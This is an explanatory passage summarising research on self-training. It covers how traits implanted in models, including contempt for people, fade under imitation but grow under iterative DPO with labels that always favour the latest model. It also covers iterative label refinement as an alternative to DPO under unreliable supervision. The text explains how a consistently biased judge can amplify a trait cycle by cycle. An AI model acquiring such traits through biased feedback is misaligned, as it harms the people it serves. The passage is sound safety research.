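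Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a model's traits grow stronger when it trains on its own output. "Idempotent" means that repeating the process changes nothing further. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or contempt for people, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the responses showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

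Traits mostly faded or stayed the same when the models simply imitated earlier text and each cycle restarted from the initial model. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. A trait counted as having grown if its score in any cycle from the fourth onward was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with that trait. Some increases depended on chance. When Roe and colleagues repeated one of the chat experiments with the same first model but different random seeds, the trait did not grow in any of the ten runs.

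DPO gave a different result. The pairs were labelled by source, with the latest model's response always chosen and the initial model's always rejected. Optimism and the mystical tone grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale, when each cycle continued from the latest model, but mostly stopped growing when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Both versions used the same labelling rule, so the difference must come from the starting weights and the reference model.

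Continuing from the latest model strengthens the trait more than restarting from the initial model does. Let L be the log-ratio of a response's probability under the latest model to its probability under the initial one. Responses with a high L are typical of the trait, and the implicit reward that best fits these labels is L, up to a constant. At DPO's optimum, restarting gives a new log-ratio of L/β, while continuing gives L + L/β. At β = 1, restarting therefore reproduces the trait at the same strength, and continuing doubles the log-ratio every cycle.

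At β = 0.1, however, the optimum after a restart is 10L, so restarting should also amplify the trait if training is long enough. Roe and colleagues found one exception that fits this prediction. With a large dataset and a learning rate that did not decay, traits grew after a restart, although they stopped growing after the second cycle. Restarting therefore seems to protect a model partly because each cycle is short.

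The labels in this experiment favoured the trait every time, as a biased judge might. The results therefore show how a consistent error can grow, but they don't imply that random flips would do the same. The small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait also limit how far the results apply to commercial training. As the trait grew under DPO, the responses stayed fairly coherent, but their sentences became much shorter, which would help a developer notice the change.

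### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Unreliable comparisons can also be used for something other than DPO. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied larger models that learn from smaller ones in school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The smaller model first wrote example answers (demonstrations) for the larger model to imitate, then compared pairs of the larger model's responses for several rounds of DPO.

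DPO improved little or not at all on imitation alone, and sometimes made the model worse. It did help on the mathematics problems when a perfect judge compared the answers, so the unreliable comparisons were at least part of the problem. Ye and colleagues also found that adjusting β did not solve it. A small β let the model learn the judge's mistakes, while a large one prevented the large changes needed to unlearn errors in the demonstrations. They expect errors from weak supervisors to be systematic, unlike the random flips in Fu and Xue's experiment.

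Their alternative, iterative label refinement, changes the demonstrations between rounds.

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, but change at most 15% of the dataset in each round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
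5. Train a new model from the original base model on the revised dataset.

Step 2 stops a model from repeating mistakes it has memorised for the same question, and step 5 discards the previous model's weights. A wrong comparison can therefore carry over only as a bad demonstration, which a later round can still replace.

Label refinement outperformed DPO in all four combinations of task and model size that Ye and colleagues tested with unreliable comparisons. Replacing demonstrations without using the comparisons made the models worse. A test with human workers, who had one or two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison, produced similar results. Over two rounds, label refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter model quickly and steadily, while DPO improved slowly with a large β and levelled off with a small one.

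Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Improvement also depends on how often the new answers are correct compared with the demonstrations. Suppose that half the demonstrations and 60% of the new answers are correct, independently of each other, and that the judge errs in 40% of the cases where exactly one is correct. Without the 15% cap, replacement would fix 18% of the dataset and spoil 8%. If 80% of the demonstrations were already correct, it would fix 7% and spoil 13%. Replacing only the demonstrations where the judge is most confident reduces this risk if the judge is more often right when it is more confident.

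The comparison with DPO does not show which part of label refinement matters most. Label refinement restarts from the initial model every round, trains by imitation and repairs the demonstrations, while the DPO runs continued from the latest model and left the demonstrations unchanged. Label refinement also made better use of accurate comparisons than DPO did when the demonstrations were unreliable, so some of its advantage probably comes from repairing the demonstrations rather than from tolerating wrong comparisons. Running DPO from the same initial model in every round would help separate the two effects.
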